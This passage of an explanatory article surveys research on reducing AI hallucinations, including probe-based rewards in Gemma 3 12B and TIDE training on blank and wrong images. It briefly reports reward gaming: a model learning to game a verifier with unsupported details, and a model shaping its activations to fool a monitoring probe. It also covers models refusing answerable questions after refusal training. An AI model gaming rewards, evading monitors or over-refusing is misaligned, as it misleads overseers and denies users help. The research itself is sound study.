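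Luo and colleagues compared the reward with their own method, *calibration-aware generation*, in which a model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer on the reliable steps. The method raised the combined score by up to 13 points and shortened the answers of three Qwen models by 56% to 63%. However, the labels show whether outside evidence supports a step, not whether the user supplied it.

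The binary reward is also poorly suited to embellishment because the verifier looks for contradictions, so a detail that no retrieved passage mentions isn't penalised. No web page describes Ana's house move, so a note that mentions the piano would earn the full reward. Training could favour such details over public facts, which a web page might contradict. Chen and colleagues don't report this effect, and their model's biographies contained fewer unsupported claims after training. But they trained on requests for checkable facts and tested on factual questions, so they didn't test how the reward affects unrequested private details.

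### Using a model's internal doubt as a reward

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used internal signs of doubt in Google's Gemma 3 12B to train the model to correct itself. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

First they needed labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, marked which claims in Gemma's long answers were unsupported and judged attempts to fix them. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these judgements. The finished system works in four steps:

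1. One probe finds the names, dates and other checkable claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each one is to be unsupported.
2. When this estimate is high, Gemma reconsiders the claim in a separate exchange. It can keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction. During training, the researchers multiply this score by Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.
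4. Training reinforces the attempts with the highest rewards.

The system can insert the correction into the answer before Gemma continues. Doing this, with 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. The software chose among the attempts by taking a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, then picking the attempt that the probe scored highest.

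The 58% reduction has three parts. Gemma invented less even without help, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Fixing or withdrawing existing claims accounts for another 13. The largest part, 35 points, comes from Gemma inventing less in the text that followed inserted corrections.

When Prasad and colleagues kept the corrections out of the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma, without the new training, achieved a similar reduction with the same probes and its own corrections inserted. Much of the benefit therefore comes from interrupting the model at the right moment.

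The system still corrected or properly retracted only about a third of the hallucinations that remained in the trained model's answers. The probes caught 56% of them. Of those caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini produced both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the results may reflect its mistakes.

Computing the reward with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Users still have to pay for up to 32 attempts at each correction. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points on a test of general knowledge. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections caused the rest of an answer to break down.

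Training on a probe's output also risks teaching the model to produce activations that score well on the probe instead of answers that are true, which would make the probe useless for monitoring. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of Gemma as it read the new text. The probes still worked after training, but the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change this.

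Unlike the binary reward, this method didn't depend on Gemma making fewer claims. Its answers averaged 63.6 checkable claims before training and 63.4 after, or 59.1 with corrections inserted. The method also used information that Gemma couldn't express in writing. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections, the success rate was almost 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's written ratings of its own corrections.

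That information concerns whether a claim is likely to have support on the web, not whether the user supplied it. The test questions also called for long factual answers, so they don't show whether the probes would detect an invented piano in a thank-you note. Even if they did, Gemma would have no correct detail to put in its place. A retraction in the middle of the note would confuse Ana, so the software would need to show it to the user separately or remove the sentence about the piano.

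### Training on blank and wrong images

A model that describes a missing image was usually trained without examples in which the image was missing. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested a direct remedy, a two-stage training method called TIDE.

The first stage trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language model. It scores the question against the right image and four wrong ones, and tries to make the right image score highest. If *s*₀ is the score of the right image and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the scores of the others, the loss is:

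loss = −ln( e^(s₀/0.2) / Σ e^(s_k/0.2) )

The sum covers all five images. If the model ignores the images, all five scores are equal and the loss is ln 5, or about 1.6. The model can lower the loss only by telling the images apart.

The second stage teaches the model how to respond, using 3,000 questions that are each paired with four images: the right one, a blank one, a different one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and an unrelated one. The model learns to answer when it has the right image, and otherwise to respond that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

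The researchers applied TIDE to ten models and repeated the training with different random settings for three of them, for a total of 15 runs. The models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards. An answer also counts as a mirage in this evaluation if the image doesn't show what the question asks about. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge reported too many mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

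The improvement varied by image type. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate fell from 74% to 0.4% for blank images and from 24% to 4% for unrelated ones, but only from 38% to 24% for images of the same kind. To decline to answer in those last cases, a model has to detect that the particular X-ray doesn't show what the question describes.

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the same model using only the second stage, with a different set of examples each time. The middle columns show the rate of mirages.

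| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Unrelated image | Declined the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The fourth row shows the results of general refusal training. The model saw the right images with questions that couldn't be answered from them, and learned to decline in the same words that TIDE uses. Its overall mirage rate was still 77%, compared with 45% for the original model. Learning to decline some questions didn't teach it to check whether it had the evidence to answer others. It needed examples in which the question stayed the same and the image changed.

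The last row also suggests the first stage may not be needed. The second stage alone cut the overall rate of mirages in this model to 6%, about as low as the best runs with both stages. In a separate test, the first stage alone raised the rate from 45% to 73%.

TIDE's main drawback is that models sometimes decline to answer questions about images they were given. The rate of false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random settings. In one run with InternVL3-8B, it reached 44%, and accuracy on the right images fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can partly adjust this after training. In one case, making the first word of a refusal less likely reduced false abstention from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

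Simpler methods had other drawbacks. Instructing the original Qwen model to abstain when the image didn't support an answer reduced its mirages to 7%, but it also declined to answer 38% of the questions about the right images. Asking it to judge the image before answering nearly eliminated mirages, but it then declined 71% of those questions. A separate program that rejected unsuitable images matched TIDE's rate of mirages and led to slightly fewer false abstentions. However, the model then answered only 38% of the questions about the right images correctly, compared with 45% after TIDE.

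TIDE comes closer than the other three methods to teaching a model to track what it was given. It trains the model to decline when the right image is missing, even if a guess would be correct. The training carried over to kinds of images it hadn't included and to a different set of questions, where mirages fell from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. But every question asked for the detail that the model invented, so the experiment doesn't test details that nobody requested.

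A version for text could use pairs of requests for thank-you notes. In one, the user says the move was on Saturday, and the example note mentions the day. In the other, the user doesn't give a day, and the note leaves it out. The model would learn to omit the missing detail but still write the note. The examples would probably have to cover many kinds of detail, since training on blank images did nothing to stop mirages about wrong images. A model that learned to leave out missing days might still invent other details, such as a piano that the user never mentioned.
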